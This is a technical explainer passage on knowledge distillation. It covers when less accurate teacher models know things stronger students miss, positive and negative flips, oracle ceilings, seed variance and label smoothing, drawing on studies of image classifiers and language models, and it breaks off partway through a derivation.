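# What weaker models know that stronger models do not, and how it can be transferred

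## Teachers, students and what "weaker" means

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make a smaller model that imitates a large, accurate one, so the teacher is normally the better of the two. However, accuracy is an average over many inputs, and a less accurate model can still be right on particular inputs where a more accurate one is wrong. Whatever lets it do so is called complementary knowledge. Several research groups have tried to transfer this knowledge from the less accurate model to the more accurate one; some of their students improved and others got worse. Related research trains strong models on labels produced by weak ones, where the open question is whether any of the strong model's improvement comes from what the weak model knows.

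### What a classifier puts out

Many of these experiments use classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of this work, has 1,000 classes. For each class the network computes one number, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

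$$\sigma_j(z) = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for "cat", "lynx" and "truck" become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A language model also turns logits into probabilities at every step of a text, where the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Top-1 accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is correct.

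Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss. With true labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Pretraining is a first, long round of training on a large body of data, and fine-tuning continues from the resulting parameters on a narrower task. The word "pretrained" can mean different things in different fields. In papers on image models, it often describes a network that has already finished training on the task in question, while a pretrained language model has usually been trained on a large amount of general text and no labels for the task.

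### Distillation

A trained network's probabilities contain more information than a true label, which identifies only the correct class. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a network shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". The full distribution over the classes is called a soft target, and distillation trains the student to reproduce it.

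A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the informative small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it. At $T = 4$, the probabilities of cat, lynx and truck in the example above become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The student uses the same temperature during training and $T = 1$ afterwards.

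The training also needs a measure of how far the student's distribution $q$ is from the teacher's distribution $p$. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log (p_j / q_j)$, which is zero when the two agree and grows when the student gives little probability to a class that the teacher favours. Most versions of distillation mix this teacher term with the ordinary cross-entropy on the true label. For an input with true class $y$, teacher logits $z_t$ and student logits $z_s$, the mixed loss is

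$$L = \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T) \,\|\, \sigma(z_s/T)\big) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\,\big(-\log \sigma_y(z_s)\big)$$

averaged over the training inputs. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts against the label. The factor $T^2$ is there because the teacher term's gradients (the signals that move the parameters) shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so that without it every change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. On an input where the teacher is wrong, the terms pull the student in different directions. At $\lambda = 1$ the label drops out, and nothing in the loss tells the teacher's mistakes apart from its correct answers.

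Hinton and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the teacher's information, because the smaller network had no regularization (no measure against overfitting) when trained on labels alone, and soft targets are a form of regularization whatever they contain. A second test gives stronger evidence that the student learned from the teacher. The researchers removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected a single number in the student, its overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Its ability to recognise them could only have come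 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

### Why the teacher is usually the better model

The method grew out of a problem of storage and speed. In 2006, the best classifiers were often ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of models into one answer. These were too large for handheld devices and too slow for a company like Google, so Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed them into smaller, faster models in *Model compression* (2006). Hinton and colleagues had the same purpose and called their teacher "the cumbersome model". In their speech-recognition experiment, one network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, ten networks together classified 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten classified 60.8%.

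If the purpose is compression, the teacher has to be better than the student, or there would be no reason to copy it. This suggests a general rule that a stronger teacher makes a better student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, call this a long-standing assumption and dispute it for language model pretraining. The loss does not require a stronger teacher. It can be computed from any teacher's logits, so whether a given teacher helps has to be tested by experiment.

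### Three senses of "weaker"

A model can be weaker than another because it has fewer parameters, has had less training, or is less accurate at some task. People use these meanings interchangeably because bigger models with more training generally score better. But smaller or less-trained models score higher often enough that the distinction matters.

A larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) uses a set of ImageNet models in its experiments that includes Mixer-L16, with 208 million parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 72.07%, and XCiT-nano, with 3 million parameters and an accuracy of 73.92%. The set also includes two versions of Mixer-B16 that have the same number of parameters but score 76.61% and 82.30%, so the gap must come from differences in training.

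Lu and Liu varied size and training separately by pretraining language models of four sizes on six amounts of text. Their model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 40.1% on 15 benchmarks, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, averaged 39.4%. The smaller model is weaker if judged by size, but it had more training and was slightly more accurate.

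Even in the third sense, which model is weaker depends on the test. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On text similar to their training data, Lu and Liu's largest model (8 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens) had a perplexity of 12.8, and their smallest, trained on 100 billion tokens, had 13.7. On text from 11 other sources the order reversed, with 18.5 for the large model and 17.8 for the small one. It is safest to use "weaker" alone only to mean "less accurate on the stated test", and to say "smaller" or "less trained" when that is the intended meaning.

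### Positive and negative flips

To find out whether a weaker teacher knows anything the student does not, one has to compare the two models input by input, because accuracy alone cannot show it. A positive flip is an input that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not, and a negative flip is the reverse. Roth and colleagues measure complementary knowledge by the share of positive flips.

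Suppose that a student gets 850 of 1,000 images right, that a teacher gets 800 right, and that 30 of these are positive flips. Everything else follows:

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 770 | 80 (negative flips) | 850 |
| Student wrong | 30 (positive flips) | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The teacher's correct answers are the images that both models get right plus the positive flips, 770 + 30. The student's are the images that both get right plus the negative flips, 770 + 80. Subtract one from the other and the shared images cancel. With $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ for the shares of positive and negative flips,

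$$\rho^{+} - \rho^{-} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{teacher}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{student})$$

which here is 3% − 8% = 80% − 85%. A less accurate teacher therefore always brings more negative flips than positive ones. That is arithmetic and holds for every pair of models. The size of $\rho^{+}$ is an empirical matter, and the two accuracies barely restrict it: in this example it could lie anywhere between zero, if the teacher's correct answers were all among the student's, and 15%, if the teacher were right on every image that the student misses.

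Other papers use different names for the same quantities. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) uses "error inconsistency" for the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right, which is $\rho^{+} + \rho^{-}$, or 11% in the example. Together with the two accuracies, it determines both flip rates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studies the replacement of an old model by a new one and names flips from the new model's perspective, so a negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If the old model is the teacher, that is a positive flip as defined above.

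Some flips arise by chance rather than from anything the models' makers did differently. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

### The oracle ceiling

Research on combining classifiers has long used the term "Oracle" for an abstract model that always selects a classifier with the correct label, if one exists (*META-DES.Oracle*, 2018). In the example, an Oracle choosing between the two models for each image gets 880 images right, the student's 850 plus the 30 positive flips. Its accuracy is always the student's accuracy plus $\rho^{+}$, so choosing between the two models can improve on the student's accuracy by at most the share of positive flips.

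Nobody can build this oracle selector, because it needs the true labels before it chooses. Routers, programs that decide which of several language models should answer a query, fall short of it. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best of them scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average, but the model with the better average is often not the one that gets a particular query right.

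The oracle can also overstate how much choosing between language models would help. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. If two models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly, an oracle built from one recorded answer per model will be right three times in four, although choosing either model would be right only half the time. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drew 30 answers per model to each of 500 mathematics problems. For one pair of models, the single-answer oracle's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending only on which answers were kept. Picking the better model for each problem would have added an estimated 0.58 percentage points to the accuracy of the better model alone. The distortion is not always so large relative to the gap. When Lu and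 colleagues repeated their calculation with majority labels from ten samples, the oracle's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

The ceiling applies to choosing between two finished models. Distillation changes the student, so a distilled student could in principle learn to correctly classify some of the 120 images that both models miss, but it could also score below 850.

### Students with and without something to lose

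A student trained from scratch starts with random parameters and near-chance accuracy, so it has no existing knowledge for a bad teacher to damage. The natural baseline is an identical student trained on the labels alone. Students in the tradition of Buciluǎ and Hinton are trained from scratch, as are Lu and Liu's.

Roth and colleagues used students that had already been trained and compared each one with its own earlier self. Their measure, the transfer delta, is accuracy after the transfer minus accuracy before it, in percentage points. If the student in the example copied its teacher perfectly, it would gain 30 images but lose the 80 negative flips, for a transfer delta of −5 points. To improve, it has to adopt more of the teacher's answers on the 30 than on the 80, and the plain teacher term does not distinguish the two groups. A trained network's loss of abilities during further training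 on new targets is called catastrophic forgetting. A report that a weak teacher "helped" therefore means different things for the two kinds of student, and a result for one is poor evidence about the other.

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong student trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. The term comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The student in these experiments falls between the two kinds above because it has had general pretraining but no training on the task. Burns and colleagues expected the student to surpass the supervisor because they thought the supervisor only needed to bring out what the student had learned in pretraining, not teach it anything new. This is called elicitation, and in a particular experiment it can be hard to distinguish from the transfer of knowledge that the supervisor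 has and the student lacks.

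## How often weaker models are right where stronger ones are wrong

Roth and colleagues counted positive flips among the image classifiers in timm, a public library with hundreds of models trained on ImageNet. They drew 466 teacher–student pairs at random, covering 301 models, and compared each pair on the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs not used in training. Teachers that were more accurate than their students had positive flips on a large share of the images. For these pairs, the share must be at least as large as the gap in accuracy. The share fell with less accurate teachers but levelled off near 2%, even for teachers up to 20 points less accurate than their students.

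The weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong on 2% of the validation set, or 1,000 photographs. If the weaker model is the teacher and is 20 points less accurate than its student, the student must be right and the teacher wrong on 22% of the photographs (the 20-point gap plus the 2%), or 11,000. The teacher could therefore mislead the student on eleven times as many photographs as it could correct.

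### Guessing and independent errors as baselines

To judge whether 2% is a lot, Roth and colleagues compared it with guessing. A random guess among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, but it only counts as a positive flip if the student is wrong on that image. For a student with 30% errors, guessing should therefore produce positive flips on 0.1% × 0.3 = 0.03% of images. They measured about the same rate when they used a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) with random parameters as the teacher.

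The measured 2% is far above this, so blind guessing cannot explain it. But guessing is an easy baseline to beat. We would expect a classifier that is right on 65% of all images to do better than guessing on almost any subset of them, including the images that a better classifier misses.

A more demanding baseline assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so that a student's mistake on an image gives no information about whether the teacher will get it right. The share of positive flips is then the teacher's accuracy multiplied by the student's error rate:

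$$\rho^{+}_{\text{indep}} = \mathrm{acc}(\text{teacher}) \times \big(1 - \mathrm{acc}(\text{student})\big)$$

For a student with 84.6% accuracy and a teacher with 64.6%, this is 0.646 × 0.154, or about 10%. The table compares the measured level with this figure and with the case where the student gets right everything the teacher gets right.

| Student 84.6%, teacher 64.6% | No positive flips | 2% positive flips | Independent errors |
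|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.6% | 62.6% | 54.7% |
| Only the teacher right (positive flips) | 0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Only the student right (negative flips) | 20.0% | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| Both wrong | 15.4% | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| Teacher's accuracy on the student's errors | 0% | 13% | 64.6% |

With 2% positive flips, the teacher is right on 74% of the images the student gets right and 13% of those the student gets wrong. Their errors overlap heavily, and the pair is much closer to the first column than to the last. Some overlap is unavoidable, because most classifiers get blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs wrong and these models learned from the same training images. Independence is therefore too high a baseline, while guessing is too low.

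In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) had earlier studied the same quantity, the share of positive flips from the less accurate of two models. They called it the dominance probability, although, confusingly, a low value means that the better model dominates. Among 66 ImageNet models it was always below 9%, and for 76% of pairs it was below 5%. It also shrank as the gap in accuracy grew, as in Roth and colleagues' data. Mania and Sra concluded that accurate models get right most of what less accurate models get right, and used this as the main assumption in a proof about how accuracies change from one test set to another.

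Mania and Sra's paper also allows a check on the independence calculation. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) had computed the similarity of all 2,145 pairs of these 66 models, meaning the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. According to Mania and Sra, the similarities on ImageNet were about 0.25 higher than independent errors would produce. Similarity equals one minus the accuracy gap minus twice the share of positive flips, so with the accuracies held fixed, 0.25 more similarity means 12.5 percentage points fewer positive flips than under independence. This shortfall is larger than the 8 points in the example above.

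### Which classes the flips fall in

If a weaker teacher has real expertise, its positive flips should gather in particular kinds of image. Roth and colleagues tested this in two ways. For each pair, they first computed what share $\pi_c$ of the positive flips belonged to each class $c$, and took the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_{c} \pi_c \log \pi_c$$

The entropy of the flips across classes fell as teachers got weaker, which means that weaker teachers' flips were concentrated in fewer classes. Entropy is zero when all the flips fall in one class and highest, at $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, when they are spread evenly over all 1,000. Even strong teachers' flips were far from evenly spread.

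Part of this trend would appear even if flips were distributed randomly across classes. With 1,000 flips and 1,000 classes, about 37% of the classes would have none, and the expected entropy would be about 6.3. With 5,000 flips, as a stronger teacher might have, it would be about 6.8. Weaker teachers have fewer flips, so their entropy should be lower even without specialisation. The raw entropies do not separate this effect from real specialisation.

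The second test measured how similar in meaning the classes with the most positive flips are. Roth and colleagues ranked the classes by their number of positive flips and selected the top classes that together accounted for 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of all positive flips. They then compared the selected classes using the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The classes with the most flips were on average nearly twice as similar to each other as ImageNet classes in general. Roth and colleagues call such groups a teacher's "relative areas of expertise".

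Random scatter would not produce groups of related classes, so this is better evidence than the entropy. But the student's mistakes could also explain the grouping. A positive flip requires a mistake by the student, and classifiers make most of their mistakes among classes that look alike, such as ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds. These classes are also close in meaning, so positive flips would form related groups even if the teacher were not especially good at recognizing dogs. A stricter test would compare the flip classes with the classes in which the student errs most, instead of with all 1,000.

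### Two runs of one recipe also disagree

Neither guessing nor independence accounts for the flips that arise by chance between two runs of the same training, as with the two ImageNet networks of Yan and colleagues. Such runs differ in random choices such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the training data.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured this effect and its causes. They trained a small network five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each run was right on about 91.7% of the test images, but two runs gave different answers on 8.0% of them. When the runs shared their starting parameters, the disagreement fell to 5.7%. Sharing only the order of the data made almost no difference. When both were fixed, the disagreement disappeared on ordinary processors, but 3.7% remained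 on graphics processors (the usual hardware for training), because they don't do arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

Models can disagree more on harder tasks. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), a network was right on about 66% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and different training runs of it disagreed on 29% of the images. Averaging each run's parameters over the course of training reduced the disagreement to 15%.

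Two networks of equal accuracy have equally many positive and negative flips, so positive flips make up half of their disagreements, or less if the networks sometimes give different wrong answers. The rate of positive flips is therefore at most 4% for the CIFAR-10 runs, and at most 5.2% for the two ImageNet networks of Yan and colleagues, which disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Both limits are higher than the 2% that Roth and colleagues found for much weaker teachers.

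To see how chance affects a comparison of two different models, let $p_s(x)$ be the probability that a fresh run of the student's recipe produces a network that is right on image $x$, and $p_t(x)$ the same for the teacher's recipe. If the runs are independent, the expected share of positive flips is the average over all images of

$$p_t(x)\,\big(1 - p_s(x)\big)$$

Suppose the student's recipe gets a certain image right nine times in ten, and the teacher's gets it right six times in ten. The student's recipe is clearly better on that image, but 6% of comparisons will still record a positive flip, where the teacher is right and the student is wrong. A count of flips from one run of each model includes both such cases and images on which the teacher's recipe really is better.

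This kind of luck could account for the whole 2%. If a second run of the student would correct 4% of the images, and a much weaker teacher gets half of those right, there will be 2% positive flips even if the teacher's recipe is no more reliable than the student's on any image. Roth and colleagues report no comparison between two runs of the same recipe, so their measurement doesn't show how much of the 2% is luck. Training the student again can correct errors caused by bad luck, and would probably correct more of them than the weak teacher could. A weak teacher is therefore of special interest only for images that the student's recipe would usually get wrong.

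### Estimating how many differences are reliable

Repeating the training many times lets researchers tell the two kinds of flip apart. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, did this for BERT, a 2018 language model used mostly for classifying text. They used five sizes, from MINI, with 4 layers, to LARGE, with 24. They pretrained each size ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices), then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 50 models per size for each task. Most of their results concern MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

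A single comparison on MNLI gave results much like those on ImageNet. One LARGE model was right where one BASE model (the second-largest size) was wrong on 7% of the examples. The BASE model was right where the LARGE model was wrong on 4.5%, and these are its positive flips. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of the examples, even though their accuracies were only 0.1 points apart.

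For any one example, the variance of a model's correctness across runs is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. This is also the probability that a first run is right and a second is wrong. Zhong and colleagues estimate LARGE's average variance at 0.007 from pretraining and 0.043 from fine-tuning, for a total of 0.05. With two separately trained LARGE models, each should therefore be right and the other wrong on about 5% of examples. The figure for BASE was 4.5%, so the weaker model could correct no more of LARGE's errors than a second LARGE model could have.

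The same figures suggest that luck makes up a larger share of the errors as models improve. Variance across runs contributed 0.050 of LARGE's expected error rate of 0.161, or almost a third, and 0.053 of MINI's 0.256, or about a fifth.

To find reliable differences, Zhong and colleagues defined a model size's instance accuracy as the probability, over all seeds, that it gets a given example right. They call an example "decaying" if the larger size has the lower instance accuracy on it. With only a few runs the estimates are noisy, and some examples will look as if they decay by accident. They dealt with this in three steps:

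1. For each example, they subtracted the smaller size's share of correct runs from the larger size's. They then counted the examples on which the difference was at or below a negative threshold $t$, such as −0.4. Call the share of such examples $\hat D(t)$.
2. They shuffled the models into two mixed groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. The groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them is luck. The share of examples on which one group fell behind the other by as much as the threshold is $D'(t)$.
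3. They subtracted the second share from the first.

The result is a lower bound on the true share of decaying examples, provided that all runs are independent:

$$\text{Decay} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat D(t) - D'(t)\big]$$

The proof considers examples one at a time. If the larger size is at least as accurate on an example, the mixed groups are at least as likely to show a drop by chance as the real comparison is, so the subtraction removes at least as much as chance added. If the larger size is less accurate, the example should be counted, and it adds at most one to the count. The bound holds for every threshold, so the researchers used the one that gave the highest value. They estimate that this choice inflates the bound by roughly a tenth.

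Fine-tuned models that share a pretraining run are not independent, so for their strictest estimate Zhong and colleagues combined the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one. This left ten independent models per size. At a threshold of −0.4, LARGE appeared to be worse than MINI on 4.22% of MNLI examples, compared with 0.35% for the shuffled groups, so LARGE was worse on at least 3.9%, although it was about 10 points more accurate overall. By the same strict estimate, LARGE was worse than BASE on at least 1.2% of examples, compared with the 4.5% from a single pair of models. Across the three tasks, LARGE was worse than MINI on at least 1% to 4% of examples.

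These are lower bounds, so the remaining flips are not all luck. But an example counts as decaying even if the larger model is only slightly less reliable on it. The small model was nearly always right and the large one nearly always wrong (a threshold of −0.9) on only 0.9% of MNLI examples, and almost none of those could be due to chance.

The bound also rose as the smaller model got weaker. In the looser estimate, which treats all 50 runs as independent, LARGE was worse than BASE on at least 2.1% of MNLI examples, than MEDIUM on at least 4.0%, than SMALL on at least 5.2% and than MINI on at least 5.9%. Bigger differences are easier to detect, which may explain part of the increase. But if image models behave similarly, a very weak teacher's flips could include a larger share of reliable differences than a nearly equal teacher's, even though the very weak teacher has fewer flips in total.

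Some of the examples that the small model reliably got right had wrong labels. One of the researchers reviewed 100 examples from each task without knowing which ones were decaying. On MNLI, the label was correct for 66% of the decaying examples and 86% of the others. On SST-2, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, the figures were 55% and 88%. A student that learned these wrong answers from a weaker teacher would score higher on the test without being better at the task. Most of the decaying examples were still labelled correctly, so wrong labels do not explain the whole effect. Zhong and colleagues read through the correctly labelled examples and found no pattern in what the small model was good at, whereas the ImageNet study found groups of related classes.

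The largest model had about 340 million parameters. All five sizes were trained on the same text by the same method, so the experiment isolates the effect of size. It does not show how often models trained in different ways differ reliably.

### Models trained in different ways

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues studied differences in training directly and, unlike Roth and colleagues, included repeated runs. They compared each of 82 ImageNet models with the same ResNet-50. Some differed from it only in their random starting parameters. Others differed in architecture, training objective, training data, or training settings such as the learning rate. For most of the analysis, they used only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality would not distort the result.

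Error inconsistency, the share of images on which exactly one of the two models is right, was lowest for the repeated runs and rose at each step of that list. Models trained on different data disagreed most, especially if their training objectives also differed. Since the models were about equally accurate, the share of positive flips rose with error inconsistency. Training the same model again would therefore produce only part of the disagreement found between differently trained models.

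The models' confidence was further evidence of a real difference. When only one of two repeated runs was right about an image, it was not noticeably more confident than the other. But when only one of ResNet-50 and CLIP-S, a version of CLIP, was right, it tended to be the more confident of the two. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on classes from nature, probably because CLIP had learned from a separate and very different collection of images.

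However, when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-B3, which has a different architecture but the same training data, they found some specialisation but no link to particular classes. This fits poorly with the expertise by class that Roth and colleagues describe. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured relative confidence, while Roth and colleagues counted flips, and the architecture result comes from only one pair of models. Still, it makes it somewhat more plausible that the groups of classes in Roth and colleagues' data reflect which classes contain images that students find difficult, more than what the teachers are good at.

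Another experiment tested whether the models had learned different features, the internal measurements from which a network computes its answer. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of ResNet-50 with those of a second model, selected those that varied most, and trained a simple classifier on them. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed 2,304 features when the second model was a repeated run, 1,392 when it had a different architecture, and 512 when it was trained on different data.

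A less accurate model can also improve an ensemble, which is a practical test of whether its correct answers are usable. When the two models in these ensembles disagree, the more confident one usually decides the answer. A weak partner therefore helps if it is confident when only it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Two of the partners in the table are "zero-shot" models, which classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

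| Stronger model | Accuracy | Weaker partner | Accuracy | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | CLIP-S, zero-shot | 63.3% | 77.7% | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.9% | ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 84.9% | 4.0 |
| BiT-1k | 82.9% | ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 83.2% | 0.3 |
| ALIGN, with a classifier trained on ImageNet | 84.7% | Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 85.8% | 1.1 |
| CLIP-L | 85.1% | SEResNeXt-26d | 77.6% | 85.7% | 0.6 |

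CLIP-S was almost 13 points less accurate than ResNet-50 but still improved the result. The most helpful models to add were generally those trained with a different objective, on different data, or both. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy by adding several weaker models, none above 77.5%, to BiT-1k. They chose these models for the accuracy of the combination, so 86.7% is a best case.

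Adding another run of the strong model would probably also have helped a little, by averaging out some of the random variation between runs. The gains of 0.3 and 0.6 points are therefore weak evidence that the partner contributed anything a second run would not have. EfficientNet-B3's 4-point gain is harder to explain this way, since its partner had learned from images and captions that EfficientNet-B3 never saw. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, also found that zero-shot CLIP had a high dominance probability against every other model in their collection. The strong overlap that Mania and Sra reported may be partly due to similarities in how the older ImageNet models were trained.

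### Large language models

When language models write out their answers, random sampling is another source of chance. Two comparisons from 2026 accounted for it. The advantage of choosing the better model for each problem nearly disappeared in Chen's comparison, but most of it remained in the check by Lu and colleagues. So the amount of complementary knowledge between language models seems to depend a good deal on the models and the questions.

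Testing which model is better on average cannot show how often the weaker one is right where the stronger one is wrong. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) compares larger and smaller models from the same provider with a paired statistical test, but it tests balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

Zhong and colleagues' method could be applied to sampled answers with little change. Separate answers from one fixed model are independent draws, as the bound requires, and generating them takes far less compute than separate training runs. This would identify the questions on which a particular small model is reliably better than a particular large one, but not whether the advantage comes from how the small model was trained or from luck in its one training run. Chen and Lu and colleagues also kept the trained models fixed, so their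 checks account for chance in sampling but not in training.

Controlling for variation between training runs also requires pretraining each model more than once. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, two pretrained models of each size were enough to give a lower bound above zero, whereas a standard significance test sometimes failed even with ten. But pretraining their 50 BERT models took about 3,840 hours on an eight-core TPU, Google's machine-learning processor, and today's large language models are far more expensive to train.

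## Poor teachers that helped untrained students

In early reports of poor teachers helping, the students were trained from scratch. *Knowledge Transfer Pre-training* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used a simpler, non-recurrent network as a teacher for recurrent speech recognition networks, which were difficult to train at the time. After the teacher was trained, the recurrent network learned to match its soft targets, then trained on the true labels. On held-out data, the teacher classified 45.2% of short stretches of sound correctly. A recurrent network trained only on labels reached 51.9%, and one that started with the teacher's soft targets reached 54.2%.

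The teacher was weaker only by this measure. It got 11.4% of words wrong, compared with 13.6% for the label-trained recurrent network, so it may have had something useful to pass on. But Tang and colleagues used soft targets to make the loss smoother and easier to minimise, not to transfer knowledge. In their view, the teacher only has to bring the student's parameters to a good starting point.

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a teacher network on labels, then trained a student of identical design, starting from new random parameters, to match the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, teachers of four sizes had error rates of 16.9% to 18.3%, and their students' error rates were 0.8 to 1.3 points lower. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

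To find out which part of the teacher's output helped, Furlanello and colleagues kept its highest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. This destroyed the information about which classes look alike. The students still improved by 0.3 to 0.5 points without that information, but for three of the four model sizes, most of the original gain depended on it.

Furlanello and colleagues also tried weaker teachers on a network that had an error rate of 17.7% when trained on labels. Teachers with error rates of 30.1% and 25.3% raised the network's error rate to 24.9% and 18.5%, respectively. Teachers with error rates of 20.9% and 19.1% lowered it to 17.5% and 16.8%, the latter close to the 16.7% it reached with an identical teacher. In their image experiments, they generally left the true labels out of the loss, so nothing in it corrected a bad teacher's mistakes.

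### Small and undertrained teachers

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, kept the labels in the loss and tried much worse teachers. In one set of experiments, small networks taught larger ones, instead of the usual reverse. In another, they stopped the teacher's training after 1 or 50 of the usual 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100.

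| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student | Student, labels only | Student with teacher | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | ResNet18 | 75.87% | 77.28% | 1.41 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | ResNeXt29 | 81.03% | 81.53% | 0.50 |
| ResNet18, 1 epoch | 15.48% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 70.65% | 2.27 |
| ResNet18, fully trained | 75.87% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 71.05% | 2.67 |
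| ResNeXt29, 50 epochs | 51.94% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 71.52% | 3.14 |
| ResNeXt29, fully trained | 81.03% | MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | 71.65% | 3.27 |

A teacher that was wrong on 85% of images gave its student most of the gain that the same network gave when fully trained. On Tiny-ImageNet, a teacher with 9.41% accuracy raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 55.06% to 56.22%. In later experiments in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2022), low-quality teachers also usually made training more efficient, and the best teacher was not the most accurate one.

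The comparison slightly favours distillation, because Yuan and colleagues searched for the best temperature and teacher weight, and training on labels has neither setting. But the CIFAR-100 gains are mostly several times the variation between runs, so the tuning is unlikely to explain them. The teacher's 15.48% accuracy is also far above the 1% expected from guessing, so it had learned something about the images even after one epoch.

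### How label smoothing relates to distillation

Yuan and colleagues explained these results by comparing distillation with label smoothing, an existing method for preventing overconfidence. Let $e$ be the true label written as a distribution, with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others. Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes probability $1/K$. Label smoothing trains the student on a mixture of the two:

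$$e' = (1-\lambda)\,e + \lambda\,u$$

With 100 classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the smoothed label assigns a probability of 0.901 to the correct class and 0.001 to every other class. Under an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, so training pushes the network towards extreme confidence. The loss under the smoothed label is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.901/0.001)$, about 6.8, and any larger gap raises it.

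The connection with distillation takes four steps to show. Let $q$ be the student's output, $p$ the teacher's output, and $H(a,q) = -\sum_j a_j \log q_j$ the cross-entropy with a target $a$.

1. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the loss for the smoothed label splits into two parts: $H(e',q) = (1-\lambda)H(e,q) + \lambda H(u,q)$.
2. The second part equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of the uniform distribution: $H(u,q) = \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q) + \log K$. Training can't change the constant $\log K$, so we can drop it:

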